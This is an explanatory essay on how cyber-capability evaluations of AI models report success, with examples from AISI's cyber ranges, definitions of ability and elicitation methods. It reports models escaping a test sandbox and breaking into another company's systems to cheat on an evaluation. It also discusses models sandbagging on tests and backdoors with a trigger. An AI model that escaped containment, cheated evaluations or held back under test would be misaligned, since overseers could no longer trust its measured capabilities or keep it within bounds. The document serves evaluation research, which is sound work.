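# Stating Which Harmful Tasks an AI Model Can Do: Yes-or-No Ability and Probability of Success

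## Two ways to report that a model can do a harmful task

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI model could do, or help a person do, something that causes serious harm, such as breaking into a company's computer network. AI developers run them, and so do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The evaluator usually gives the model the same task several times, and the model often succeeds on some attempts and fails on others. The evaluator can then report that the model "can" do the task, or report the share of attempts that succeeded and the conditions of the test.

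AISI's work with a cyber range called "The Last Ones" shows how much these two reports can differ. A cyber range is a simulated network that a model can attack without touching real systems. This one simulates a company network with about 20 machines on four subnets, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The model starts with access to the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours, though the abstract of *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper on the range, gives 14.

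In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps across all 10, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, so the seven unsuccessful attempts averaged about 18 steps. In May, a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

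"The model can do it" and "it succeeds 30% of the time" are both fair descriptions of the April result. AISI concluded that the model was "at least capable of" attacking small, weakly defended company systems on its own, once it had access to the network. Someone who reads that the model has passed a threshold of ability may want to act, while someone who reads the 30% figure may notice that the model failed more often than it succeeded and decide to wait. The success rate doubled in May, but "the model can do it" was already true in April, so that description doesn't reflect the change.

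The contrast is sharper in the most recent results on The Last Ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026, updated in August) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, finished the range in 1 of 10 attempts. The strongest models tested earlier had finished it in 6 and 7 of 10. Yet the agencies wrote that Kimi K3 "is capable of" attacking small, weakly defended systems, nearly the same words that AISI had used for a result of 3 out of 10. Journalists described the same ten attempts in different but accurate ways. The headline of TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports a success, while a subheading in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* says the model got "halfway", presumably because it reached step 17 on average.

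AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for the attacker. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December, AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in 12 of 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 attempts that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). When a model always succeeds or always fails, the two forms of report give nearly the same information. The problem arises when a model succeeds in only some attempts, as happened on The Last Ones.

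### Why repeated attempts end differently

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Each token affects the ones that follow, so two attempts with identical instructions can diverge early. For example, one attempt might by chance examine the right machine first, while another spends hours on a dead end. Always choosing the most probable token removes most of this variation, but small differences in the hardware's arithmetic, or in how quickly a machine on the network responds, can still make two attempts diverge.

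Long tasks magnify small differences in skill. Suppose, as a simplification, that each of the 32 steps succeeds independently with the same probability p and that one failure ends the attempt, so the probability of finishing is p³². A model then needs p of about 96.3% to finish 30% of the time, and about 98.4% to finish 60% of the time. Even a model that finishes only one attempt in ten gets each step right about 93% of the time. The real steps vary in difficulty, and a model can often retry a failed step, so these numbers only illustrate how a modest improvement at each step could double the completion rate.

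A *run* is one attempt by a model at one task, from the first instruction until the model succeeds or reaches a limit. The *budget* is that limit, measured in tokens, time or money. For The Last Ones, AISI allowed 100 million tokens per run, and models were still making progress as they neared that limit. The *scaffold* is the software that lets the model act. It passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the output, keeps a memory of earlier turns and prompts the model for its next move. A success rate describes a model together with its scaffold and budget, and changing any of the three can change the rate.

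*Elicitation* is the work an evaluator does to draw out a model's best performance, through better prompts, better tools, larger budgets or further training. Evaluators differ in how much they do. When AISI compared open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) with closed ones, it did no elicitation specific to the open models, and said that this probably made its results slightly understate those models' maximum capability.

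A *refusal* is when a model declines to do a task. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so a model can fail a run even though it has the skill to do the task. Counting such a run as an ordinary failure makes the model look less capable than it is. UK AISI and CAISI therefore tested the closed American models with system-level safeguards disabled, to reduce refusals and measure maximal capability. The public versions have those safeguards enabled.

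A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer or a rule requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI, for instance, defines a "Critical" level for cyber capability. All twelve Zero Energy runs succeeded, and AISI's researchers said that the runs supported the conclusion that both Astra models had reached this level, according to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). The researchers thus used a success rate to support a yes-or-no claim about ability.

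### Capability and propensity

All the results so far concern *capability*, which is what a model would achieve at a task if it tried, under stated conditions. *Propensity* is how often a model does something unprompted or in ordinary use. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes a closely related distinction between what a model enables someone to accomplish and whether it behaves as its developers and users intended.

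The April runs on The Last Ones tested capability. AISI told Mythos Preview to attack the network and gave it the necessary access, so the 3 out of 10 result doesn't measure whether the model would ever attack a network on its own initiative. CSIS describes an example of propensity, an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. Their operators had intended none of this. The incident is also evidence of capability, since a model that does something is able to do it. But a model that never attacks anything unprompted may still be very good at attacking.

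What a model can do and what it tends to do can move in opposite directions. GPT-6 Astra solved a range that GPT-5.6 Sol could not, but OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports, from the company's own measurements, that Astra is better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope. Refusal rates also measure what a model tends to do. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests in which people or programs try to get disallowed cyber help, against 59% for Sol. Astra may still have the skill for more than the 8.5% of tasks it didn't refuse.

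### Success probability and confidence in a claim

The statement "we are 90% sure the model succeeds at least 1% of the time" contains two kinds of percentage. The 1% is a success probability, the long-run share of runs that would succeed under fixed conditions. The 90% is the evaluator's confidence that the model's success probability is at least 1%.

An evaluator's confidence that a model can do a task and the model's probability of success change for different reasons. If the evaluator does another hundred runs and five succeed, their 90% confidence should rise to near certainty, even though the model hasn't changed. If the developer trains the model further, its probability of success may rise from 1% to 20%, and the evaluator will need new runs to find that out. An evaluator can be very sure that the probability is low after a thousand runs with ten successes, and quite unsure that it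 is high after a single successful run.

People easily mistake a success rate for the probability that a model can do a task at all. "It succeeds 30% of the time" can sound like "there is a 30% chance that it can do this". Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten runs, which is enough to show that it could do so in AISI's set-up. But ten runs give only a rough estimate of how often it would succeed over many more.

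AISI distinguishes a model's probability of success from the uncertainty of the estimate in its work on time horizons. A time horizon expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete, measured by how long human experts take. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided that the tasks resemble those in AISI's test suite. To show the uncertainty in the 16 minutes, AISI recalculated the estimate a thousand times on resampled tasks and runs and drew a band around the central 95% of the results. A reader who mistook the 95% for a success rate would overestimate the model's reliability.

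### What each form is good for, and how it misleads

Whoever enforces a capability threshold eventually needs a yes-or-no claim, because a requirement for stronger safeguards either applies to a release or does not. Such claims are also easy to pass on to people who will never look at a chart. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* reported that, within days of the April test, the British business secretary, Liz Kendall, wrote to business leaders that AI models were "becoming capable of" work that used to require rare expertise, and urged boards to discuss cyber risk regularly.

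A graded claim preserves information about reliability, cost and trend that a yes-or-no claim loses. Reporting only that two models "can" finish the range hides the difference between Kimi K3's success rate of 1 in 10 and the best model's 7 in 10. Reliability also affects the cost of each success. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85. At that price, a success costs about $280 on average for a model that succeeds 30% of the time, and $850 for one that succeeds 10% of the time. On Zero Energy, the two Astra models no longer differ meaningfully in success rate, but they still differ in cost. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports medians of $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

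The average number of steps completed can show progress that a yes-or-no answer misses. Between August 2024 and February 2026, no model tested finished The Last Ones, so the yes-or-no answer was always "no". *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that over the same period, the average number of steps completed within 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. The yes-or-no answer did not change to "yes" until April 2026.

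An evaluator can report results in both ways. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports an average success rate of 59% on one set of tests and, on another, 20 out of 22 challenges solved "at least once". Solving a challenge at least once is only one of several things that "can" might mean.

Each form invites its own mistakes. People often drop the conditions when they repeat a claim that a model "can" do something. AISI's April claim was about small, weakly defended networks that nobody was monitoring, and shortening it to "AI can hack companies" makes it much stronger. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the later Zero Energy result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. The Zero Energy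 range also had no human defenders, and a configuration error let the models start with more access than AISI had planned.

A report that a model cannot do a task can also go out of date. In April, AISI wrote that Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI added that this did not necessarily mean the model was weak at industrial attacks, because it got stuck in the office-computing part. By May, the newer checkpoint had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

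A low success rate in a graded claim may offer little reassurance if an attacker can retry freely. If each run succeeds 30% of the time independently of the others, ten runs produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. On a well-monitored network, however, the first failure might alert the defenders and end the attack. The Last Ones imposes no penalty for setting off alarms, so its success rates don't show which case applies to a real company.

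An average can also hide a complete success. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, but one run completed every step. Steps are a poor measure of effort, too. In the paper on The Last Ones, the best run completed 22 of the 32 steps, or about two-thirds, but those steps made up less than half of the time a human expert would need (about 6 of 14 hours).

A precise percentage can also seem to be a fixed property of the model, even though it depends on the scaffold, budget and network used in the test. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*, AISI called its Zero Energy findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models can probably do more than the test drew out. The result is a floor on ability, but not on how often an attack would succeed against a company with a security team. Success rates also don't come with a threshold for action. A developer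 that hears 10%, then 30%, then 60% may find each number only somewhat worse than the last and keep waiting.

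## Choosing what "can" means

UK AISI and CAISI wrote that Kimi K3 "is capable of" attacking small, weakly defended systems after it finished The Last Ones once in ten runs. Another evaluator might want five successes in ten, or successes on several different networks, before using those words. Both would be using "can" in an ordinary way. Philosophers and machine-learning researchers have proposed narrower definitions, but these conflict even in simple cases.

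Suppose that four imaginary models all get the same harmful task, such as taking over a company's network:

- The *random model* picks every token at random from its vocabulary, whatever the prompt.
- The *refusing model* has the skill but declines almost every request to use it.
- The *1% model* makes a sincere attempt every time and succeeds once in a hundred attempts.
- The *coached model* succeeds only when the prompt supplies the main steps of the solution.

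### Success under some set of conditions

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) argue that succeeding at a task once isn't enough to show that a model has the ability to do it. One of their reasons involves UNIFORM, a model that picks every token at random, with equal probability. UNIFORM has some chance of producing any text that a language model produces, including the commands for a working attack. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ for one particular 20-token answer. But it isn't zero, so if any possible success were enough, UNIFORM would have every skill that a language model has.

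Harding and Sharadin therefore require *reliability*, meaning success across a range of suitable versions of the task. Their running example is whether a man called Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. An examiner would show him many vases, because he could get one right by luck. Repeated runs at a single task don't quite measure this kind of reliability. AISI's ten runs at The Last Ones all targeted the same network, so they show how reliably a model takes over that network. A claim that the model can take over small, weakly defended networks in general also requires reliability across different networks.

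They add in a footnote that for some harmful outputs, such as hate speech, we may be concerned if there is any situation in which the model produces them, and they conclude that the required reliability depends on the capability. Worrying about any single success makes sense where one success does the damage. One correct set of instructions for a weapon is about as useful to its recipient as a hundred copies would be. This approach is less convincing for attacks on monitored networks, where failed attempts may alert the defenders. Even for the worst outputs, the cut-off can be very low but has to be above chance, because UNIFORM would count as dangerous if one merely conceivable success were enough.

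Adding reliability gives the definition that Harding and Sharadin call the *orthodox analysis*. A model is able to do a task if and only if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across versions of the task. They identify the model with its architecture and parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Everything else is a background condition, including the wording of the prompt, the method of picking tokens, the scaffold and any content filter. They suggest that machine-learning practitioners already use this definition.

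The definition requires only *some* set of conditions because a failure in one set-up is weak evidence of inability. Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, the underlying ability, from *performance*, the use of that ability on a particular occasion. Kevin still has the ability to spot forgeries when the lighting is bad or he is distracted. Similarly, rewriting a prompt may raise a model's score a lot without changing the model's parameters. On the orthodox analysis, the higher score shows what the model could already do. The refusing model can therefore do the task if it reliably complies in some set-up.

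But "some set of conditions" is too permissive. A prompt that contains the main steps of the solution is one such condition, so the coached model can do the task as well. Retries cause a similar problem. A scaffold that starts the 1% model 500 times and keeps any attempt that passes an automatic check would succeed about 99% of the time, if the attempts are independent. If this scaffold is a background condition, the 1% model can do the task, and with a reliable check and no limit on retries, even the random model would eventually pass. Harding and Sharadin treat scaffolds as background conditions, but think that an especially complex one amounts to a new model. They regard the choice as largely a matter of convention, so an evaluator who uses the orthodox analysis has to state which scaffolds and budgets are allowed.

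Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give conditions that would exclude at least some coaching. Their paper introduced Codex, an OpenAI model that writes computer programs. They consider a model capable of a task if it has the capacity to do it, even a latent one, and they list two conditions, either of which is sufficient:

- Somebody can make the model perform the task by prompt engineering, by fine-tuning it (training it further) on much less data than its original training used, by "model surgery", or by another technique that draws on latent capabilities "rather than adding new capabilities".
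- The model is capable of some other task that requires this one. For example, a model that can finish The Last Ones must be able to do the initial reconnaissance, so nobody needs to test that step separately.

Chen and colleagues wanted the definition so that they could show that Codex sometimes writes worse code than it could. They gave it 158 programming problems, preceded either by correct sample solutions or by samples with subtle bugs. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy samples. Lack of skill did not explain the difference, because its results after the correct samples showed that it could do better. The buggy samples might instead have lowered its performance because they were so unfamiliar, but Chen and colleagues thought this was unlikely to be a large factor, since the training data contained plenty of poor code.

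Because these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, they can support the claim that a model can do something but never the claim that it cannot. They also don't specify how often the model must succeed. Three sample problems in the paper have success probabilities of 90%, 17% and 0.5% per attempt, and the conditions leave open whether Codex is "capable" of a problem that it solves one time in 200. Deciding which skills were latent also takes judgement. Harding and Sharadin point out that fine-tuning strictly produces a different model, but they take success after very little fine-tuning as indirect evidence that the original model had the ability. They suggest that the computing power needed for fine-tuning could measure how hard the ability is to draw out, which would turn a yes-or-no question about latent skill into a graded one.

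### Success when the model tries

Harding and Sharadin's own definition handles coaching differently. Philosophers have long proposed that someone can do a thing if she would do it if she tried. Under their version for AI models, the *conditional analysis*, a model can do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which, across versions of the task, it reliably succeeds when its output is best explained as directed at the task. They use "trying" as shorthand for producing output that is best explained this way, and they don't claim that a model has a will or intentions.

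An evaluator can test whether a model is trying to do a task by changing the input. The model counts as trying if its output changes when the evaluator changes something relevant to the task, and stays the same when the evaluator changes something irrelevant. For example, if a model answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?" because it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model can pass this test even when its answers are wrong, in which case it counts as having tried and failed.

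Now suppose the prompt begins by telling the model to output 57 whatever the question is. The model again answers "57", which is correct, but it would give the same answer if the 23 in the question were changed to 24. If the prompt instead asks for a random number between 50 and 60, the model may produce 57 by luck, but it would probably produce a different number if the question were reworded. In both cases, the correct answer is not evidence that the model can add.

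In a full evaluation, the evaluator runs many versions of the task under several sets of conditions, discards every output that fails the test for trying, and measures how often the rest succeed. The model has the ability if it succeeds reliably on the remaining outputs under at least one set of conditions. The evaluator should set the test for trying in advance. Harding and Sharadin also advise caution when only a narrow range of outputs remains, since a high success rate among a handful of attempts is weak evidence.

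All this is mainly meant to exclude coincidental successes. Kevin might sort vases perfectly because he has memorised them, or because he is separating worn from well-kept vases and the worn ones happen to be the forgeries. Language models do similar things. Harding and Sharadin cite work by McCoy and colleagues on BERT, an early language model that scored well on a test of whether a conclusion follows from some premises. BERT's results largely fitted three shortcuts, one of which was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell when the researchers wrote examples in which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

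Harding and Sharadin distinguish two senses of "can" to explain why doing something may not show an ability to do it. In one sense, anything that happened was possible in the circumstances. In the other, "can" refers to a general ability that carries over to new cases, and they think this is the sense that matters in evaluations. For harmful tasks, the first sense sometimes matters too. A model that has memorised the solution to a published security exercise may fail on a new one, but that failure doesn't matter to an attacker whose target has exactly the published weakness. Harding and Sharadin allow for this by saying that a model that lacks an ability in general can still have it in an environment where it never meets an unfamiliar case.

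The test for trying is easy to apply to addition but much harder to apply to a long attack. Two runs at The Last Ones differ even when the prompts are identical, so an evaluator would have to compare something coarser than the exact output, such as which machines the model attacked and in what order. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that for some tasks every change to the input is relevant, and that behaviour alone can't separate two explanations that predict the same outputs in every case. They think evaluators may sometimes need to examine the model's internal workings instead.

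For the coached model, the conditional analysis gives a more sensible answer than the orthodox one. If an evaluator changes the steps in the prompt and the model follows the new steps to a wrong result, the best explanation of its earlier success is that it was following instructions. In that case, it can't do the whole task, though it may well be able to carry out an attack that somebody else has planned.

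The refusing model can do the task, because the evaluator discards its refusals and counts only its attempts. Harding and Sharadin argue that, for most capabilities, training on human feedback makes a model try less often without changing how likely it is to succeed when it tries. They recommend separately measuring how often it tries. By contrast, if a content filter blocks every harmful output, the model keeps its general ability, but the model and filter together lack it.

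The difficult case is a model trained to refuse so thoroughly that it never tries the task under any conditions. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but Harding and Sharadin think we would want to say that the training had removed the ability. They mention a possible fix, which adds the requirement that some action "practically available" to the model would lead to success. For a language model, they measure availability by the probability that it produces text that carries out the action, so a yes-or-no definition of ability would then depend on a probability.

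### A limit on the harm in deployment

Someone deciding whether to release a model may care less about what it could do in principle than about what will happen once people use it. For this purpose, Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability as an upper bound on the score that particular models will achieve on some risk metric in a particular deployment. The metric may be yes-or-no or a quantity, such as the number of backdoors (hidden ways in) that a model inserts into a company's code each month.

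The evaluator first chooses the metric and then builds a test task that resembles the dangerous one or includes easier parts of it. Next, the evaluator draws out the model's best performance on that test, allowing for what people might do with the model and what unusual inputs might bring out. Finally, the evaluator uses the result to estimate a bound on the original metric.

The number describes a model in a particular setting, so the same model can have many capabilities in this sense. The 1% model will succeed an average of 100 times a month if a deployment allows 10,000 attempts a month, but only once every ten months if it allows ten attempts a month. For the coached model, the bound depends on who will use it. It could be low if no user knows the main steps of the solution, but it has to be high if skilled attackers who know them will have access.

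This definition and the one from the Codex paper have opposite strengths. The Codex conditions can show that a model is capable but not that it is incapable. An upper bound can show that a model will do no more than a certain amount of harm, but a high bound doesn't show that it can do any. For example, saying that the random model succeeds in at most 100% of its attempts would be correct but useless. A bound is informative when it is low and the evaluator has good reasons for it.

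A low bound also doesn't necessarily mean a lack of skill. The post acknowledges that it has no precise way to separate skills from propensities, and its definition avoids the problem by bounding the outcome, whatever produces it. If the refusing model's refusals were certain to hold in a deployment, its bound there could be close to zero, even though it would be very good at the task if it tried. The bound can also go out of date when people find better scaffolds or training methods, so the post recommends repeating evaluations as conditions change.

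### Ability in degrees

Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, defines people's abilities in terms of a success rate. On her *success view*, an agent has the ability to do something if and only if they do it in "a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations" in which they intend to do it. Jaster calls this proportion the *modal success rate*. She later refines the definition by weighting successes by quality and by including situations where the agent has a different intention, as long as the action counts as a success in response to that intention.

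An agent's modal success rate is how often it would succeed across the relevant situations, including ones that never came up. Its track record, the share of its actual attempts that succeeded, is only evidence of that rate. Mythos Preview's track record in April was 3 successes in 10 attempts. Its modal success rate at attacking small company networks would also cover networks that AISI never built.

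Jaster grades abilities in two ways. *Reliability* is how wide a range of circumstances the agent succeeds in, and *achievement* is how good the performances are. An archer's skill is usually a matter of reliability, and a pianist's a matter of achievement. Jaster combines the two in a simple model:

SR = (m × R) + (n × A)

Here SR is the overall success rate, R is reliability, A is achievement, and m and n are weights that depend on the context. As a rough illustration, let R be the share of runs that finish The Last Ones, and A the average share of its 32 steps that a model completes. Mythos Preview had an R of 0.3 and an A of about 0.69 in its April runs, while Kimi K3 had 0.1 and about 0.53. If only reliability matters, Mythos Preview scores three times as high as Kimi K3. If both weights are 0.5, the scores are about 0.49 and 0.32, and Mythos Preview's is only roughly one and a half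 times as high.

The average isn't always the right measure of achievement. Jaster suggests that people may judge a pianist by her best performance, an emergency doctor by the worst outcomes, and a hedge fund manager by the average result. Judged by their best runs, Mythos Preview and Kimi K3 are equal, because each completed all 32 steps at least once.

Jaster still needs the plain word "can", and she explains it by comparison with "tall". Height comes in degrees, and how much of it counts as tall depends on the context. Similarly, a bad driver can truthfully say that she can drive when somebody needs a car moved across an empty parking lot, and that she can't when it has to cross a crowded city. If a model succeeds in 10% of attempts, an insurer who expects thousands of attempts might say that it "can" break into networks, while a security firm that gets a single try might say that it "cannot".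 These statements don't contradict each other, because they use different cut-offs.

The success view also requires at least one relevant situation in which the agent intends to act. Jaster uses this requirement to handle the case of a coma patient who would raise her arm if she intended to. As long as the coma is held fixed, she doesn't intend to raise it in any relevant situation, so she lacks the ability. The same goes for a brainwashed cult follower who can't form the intention to leave.

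This requirement can be applied to AI by replacing "intending" with "trying". It then excludes the random model, which never tries. A model that always refuses also never tries, but whether it has the ability depends on what the evaluator holds fixed. If the evaluator holds the refusal training fixed, the model lacks the ability, like the cult follower. If the evaluator asks what the model could do without that training, it may have the ability to a high degree. The refusing model in the list sometimes complies, so it has the ability on either reading, as long as it usually succeeds when it tries.

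### The definitions compared

| Definition | Random model | Refusing model | 1% model | Coached model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthodox analysis | Cannot | Can, if some set-up makes it comply reliably | Cannot, unless better conditions or retries raise the rate | Can |
| Codex conditions | Does not qualify | Can | Unclear, as there is no required rate | Does not qualify, if the steps add new skill |
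| Conditional analysis | Cannot | Can, if it ever tries | Cannot, unless better conditions raise the rate | Cannot do the whole task |
| Upper bound in deployment | Near zero | High, unless refusals will hold | At least 1% per attempt | Depends on whether users know the steps |
| Success view | Cannot | Can, if it ever tries | Can to a low degree | Depends on whether such help is a relevant condition |

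The definitions agree about the random model and disagree most about the coached one. Most evaluations of harmful tasks should probably combine the conditional analysis with the success view, and report the share of sincere attempts that succeed under stated conditions. Counting only sincere attempts prevents refusals from hiding a skill, and stating the conditions shows how much help the model had. Reporting a rate also lets readers choose a different cut-off. Redwood Research's bound is better suited to decisions about a single release, where safeguards and the number of users matter as much as skill.

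A yes-or-no answer needs a cut-off under any definition. Harding and Sharadin don't put a number on "reliably", and the results for The Last Ones show that the choice of number can change the answer. If we take the observed rates at face value, a 50% cut-off means that Mythos Preview could not finish the range in April but could in May. With a 5% cut-off, both versions can finish it, and so can Kimi K3.

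Stating ability as a probability of success requires choosing the conditions, such as the number of attempts allowed. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with 100 attempts at each. Both figures are correct, but each applies only to its number of attempts.

Harding and Sharadin argue that comparing models using the same prompt and scaffold can handicap some more than others, and that an evaluator should instead find the best conditions for each model.

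### Is ability a yes-or-no matter?

The best argument for a yes-or-no concept is that a model's skill must lie in its parameters, which stay the same from one run to the next. Prompts, budgets and luck only affect how much of that skill an evaluator sees. A success rate therefore reflects both the model's skill and the test conditions. If refusal training lowers the rate from 60% to 5%, a reader might think the model has become less skilled, when it has only become more likely to refuse. On this view, evaluators should use success rates as evidence of whether the model has the skill.

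The argument shows that ability is stable, but a stable property can still come in degrees, as height does. Fixed parameters also determine a probability of success under each set of conditions, and that probability is as much a fact about the model as any competence is. The 1% model, which isn't refusing or holding back, is the hardest case for the yes-or-no view. Anyone who holds that view must either call the model competent even though it fails 99 times out of 100, or say it lacks the competence and leave unexplained why it succeeds far more often than chance.

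A defender of competence can reasonably reply that the 1% model may execute the right plan perfectly but choose it only once in a hundred attempts. It would then have most of the skill already, and a small change to its prompt or training might make success common. If the model instead fails at a different point in each run, it may have no such hidden skill. The two models have the same success rate but pose different risks, so an evaluator who finds a rate of 1% should look at why the other attempts failed.

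The case for a graded concept is more practical. Expected harm depends on how often a model succeeds, and people who know the success rate can apply a cut-off that suits their own tolerance for risk. Everyday language also treats most abilities as graded, since we say that one person drives or sews better than another. Jaster says that the philosopher John Maier partly disagrees, because he holds that general abilities come in degrees but that what someone can do on a particular occasion is all-or-nothing. Jaster replies with the example of two equally good pianists, one of whom is shaky from too much coffee and can still play the piece today, but less well.

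The main objection to relying on success rates is that an attacker doesn't have to keep to the evaluator's conditions. A better scaffold next month may raise a 10% success rate to 60% without any change to the model. If "can" means that the model reliably succeeds in at least one set-up, a true claim that it can do a task stays true however methods change, as long as its parameters stay the same. A claim that it "cannot" may not last, because it means that no set-up would work, and an evaluator can test only some of them.

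## Setting and reporting the elicitation effort

An evaluator who can test only some set-ups has to choose which to try and how much effort to put into each, and those choices can change the answer. No model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. If AISI had capped its April runs at 10 million tokens instead of 100 million, Mythos Preview would have finished none of its ten attempts, and AISI might have reported that no model could take over the network.

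Besides the scaffold and budget, a success rate depends on the prompt, which may suggest how to approach the task, and on feedback, such as whether the model gets a signal that an answer is wrong while it can still try another. The evaluator also has to decide how many attempts to allow and whether one success among them is enough.

According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, a capability claim that leaves out these conditions "is really just a claim about a testing configuration". The omission matters most for claims that a model cannot do a task. The audit cites the safety organisation Apollo Research, which observed that models often fail a task without tools or a scaffold and then succeed with them.

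### From better prompts to task-specific training

The cheapest way to improve a model's performance is a better prompt, such as one that asks it to plan before it acts or to break the task into parts. Letting the model work for longer, or collecting several answers and picking the best, costs more money but takes little skill. Tools such as a command line or internet access take some setting up, and a good scaffold takes substantial engineering. Some scaffolds run several copies of a model that criticise one another's work. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes these methods and says that research has found gains comparable to using 5 to 20 times more computing power in training.

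Unlike these methods, further training changes the model's parameters. An evaluator can train a model to follow instructions in general, which also removes most refusals. The most laborious method is to train it on the dangerous kind of task, either by showing it examples of good work or by rewarding it when it succeeds.

More elicitation effort doesn't always produce a better result. The examples used to train a model for a task usually come from humans, and Redwood Research notes that a model may do better with methods no human would use. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts, so training the agents to copy the experts might have made them worse. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous cyber skills, adds that training on examples may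 not carry over to new tasks. An evaluator should therefore try several methods and report the best result.

Task-specific training can also teach a model to do something it could not do before. Redwood Research gives the example of training a model to misbehave only when the year 2024 appears in its prompt. Even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn this, so success after training would reveal very little about the model's earlier abilities. Evaluators can reduce the problem by training on some tasks and testing on different ones. If the model improves on the unfamiliar tasks, it probably had much of the skill already. But if the two sets differ too much, a model could do its best on the training tasks and still hold back on the test.

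Another check, based on the GPT-2 example, is to give a much weaker model the same training. If the weaker model improves just as much, the skill probably came from the training.

Methods that take little effort or compute can also teach a model a task. The coached model from the previous section needs only a prompt, because the prompt contains the main steps of the solution. Whether a method draws out an ability or teaches it depends on how much of the solution the evaluator supplies, and a long training run on general instructions may supply less than a single detailed prompt.

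For misuse, however, a skill that an attacker could teach the model is as dangerous as one it already has. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can train it on any data they have, so an evaluator of such a model should count taught skills if the likely attackers have suitable data. *Safety case template for frontier AI* warns that some states may have better data than the evaluator, such as a private database of software vulnerabilities. In that case, even thorough task-specific training by the evaluator could underestimate what the state would achieve.

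### How much a larger budget adds

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how scores change when AI models get much larger budgets than usual. The researchers, all at AISI, ran six models that came out between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. They used five benchmarks:

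- TerminalBench, which consists of tasks on a computer's command line
- SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering
- FrontierMath, which tests expert-level mathematics
- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which asks expert questions from many fields
- HealthBench, which tests clinical reasoning

The study also reused AISI's earlier results on two cyber benchmarks. These results cover five models on The Last Ones and ten models on a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model had to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The whole study covers twelve models.

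Every model on the main benchmarks used the same simple scaffold. When a run grew past 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier parts with the model's own summary of them so the model could keep working. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, but the run ended early if it gave essentially the same answer three times in a row.

Each model attempted each non-cyber task ten times. In five of the runs, it received only confirmation that each answer had been saved. In the other five, it received feedback on whether each answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. Each model attempted each cyber task five times and was always told when it had succeeded.

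The table shows the average gain across models from raising the budget from the usual published level to the tested level. Gains are in percentage points, except on HealthBench, which has its own points scale. Where published budgets vary, the baseline is the largest one.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain with feedback | Gain without feedback | Models still improving at the limit |
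|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
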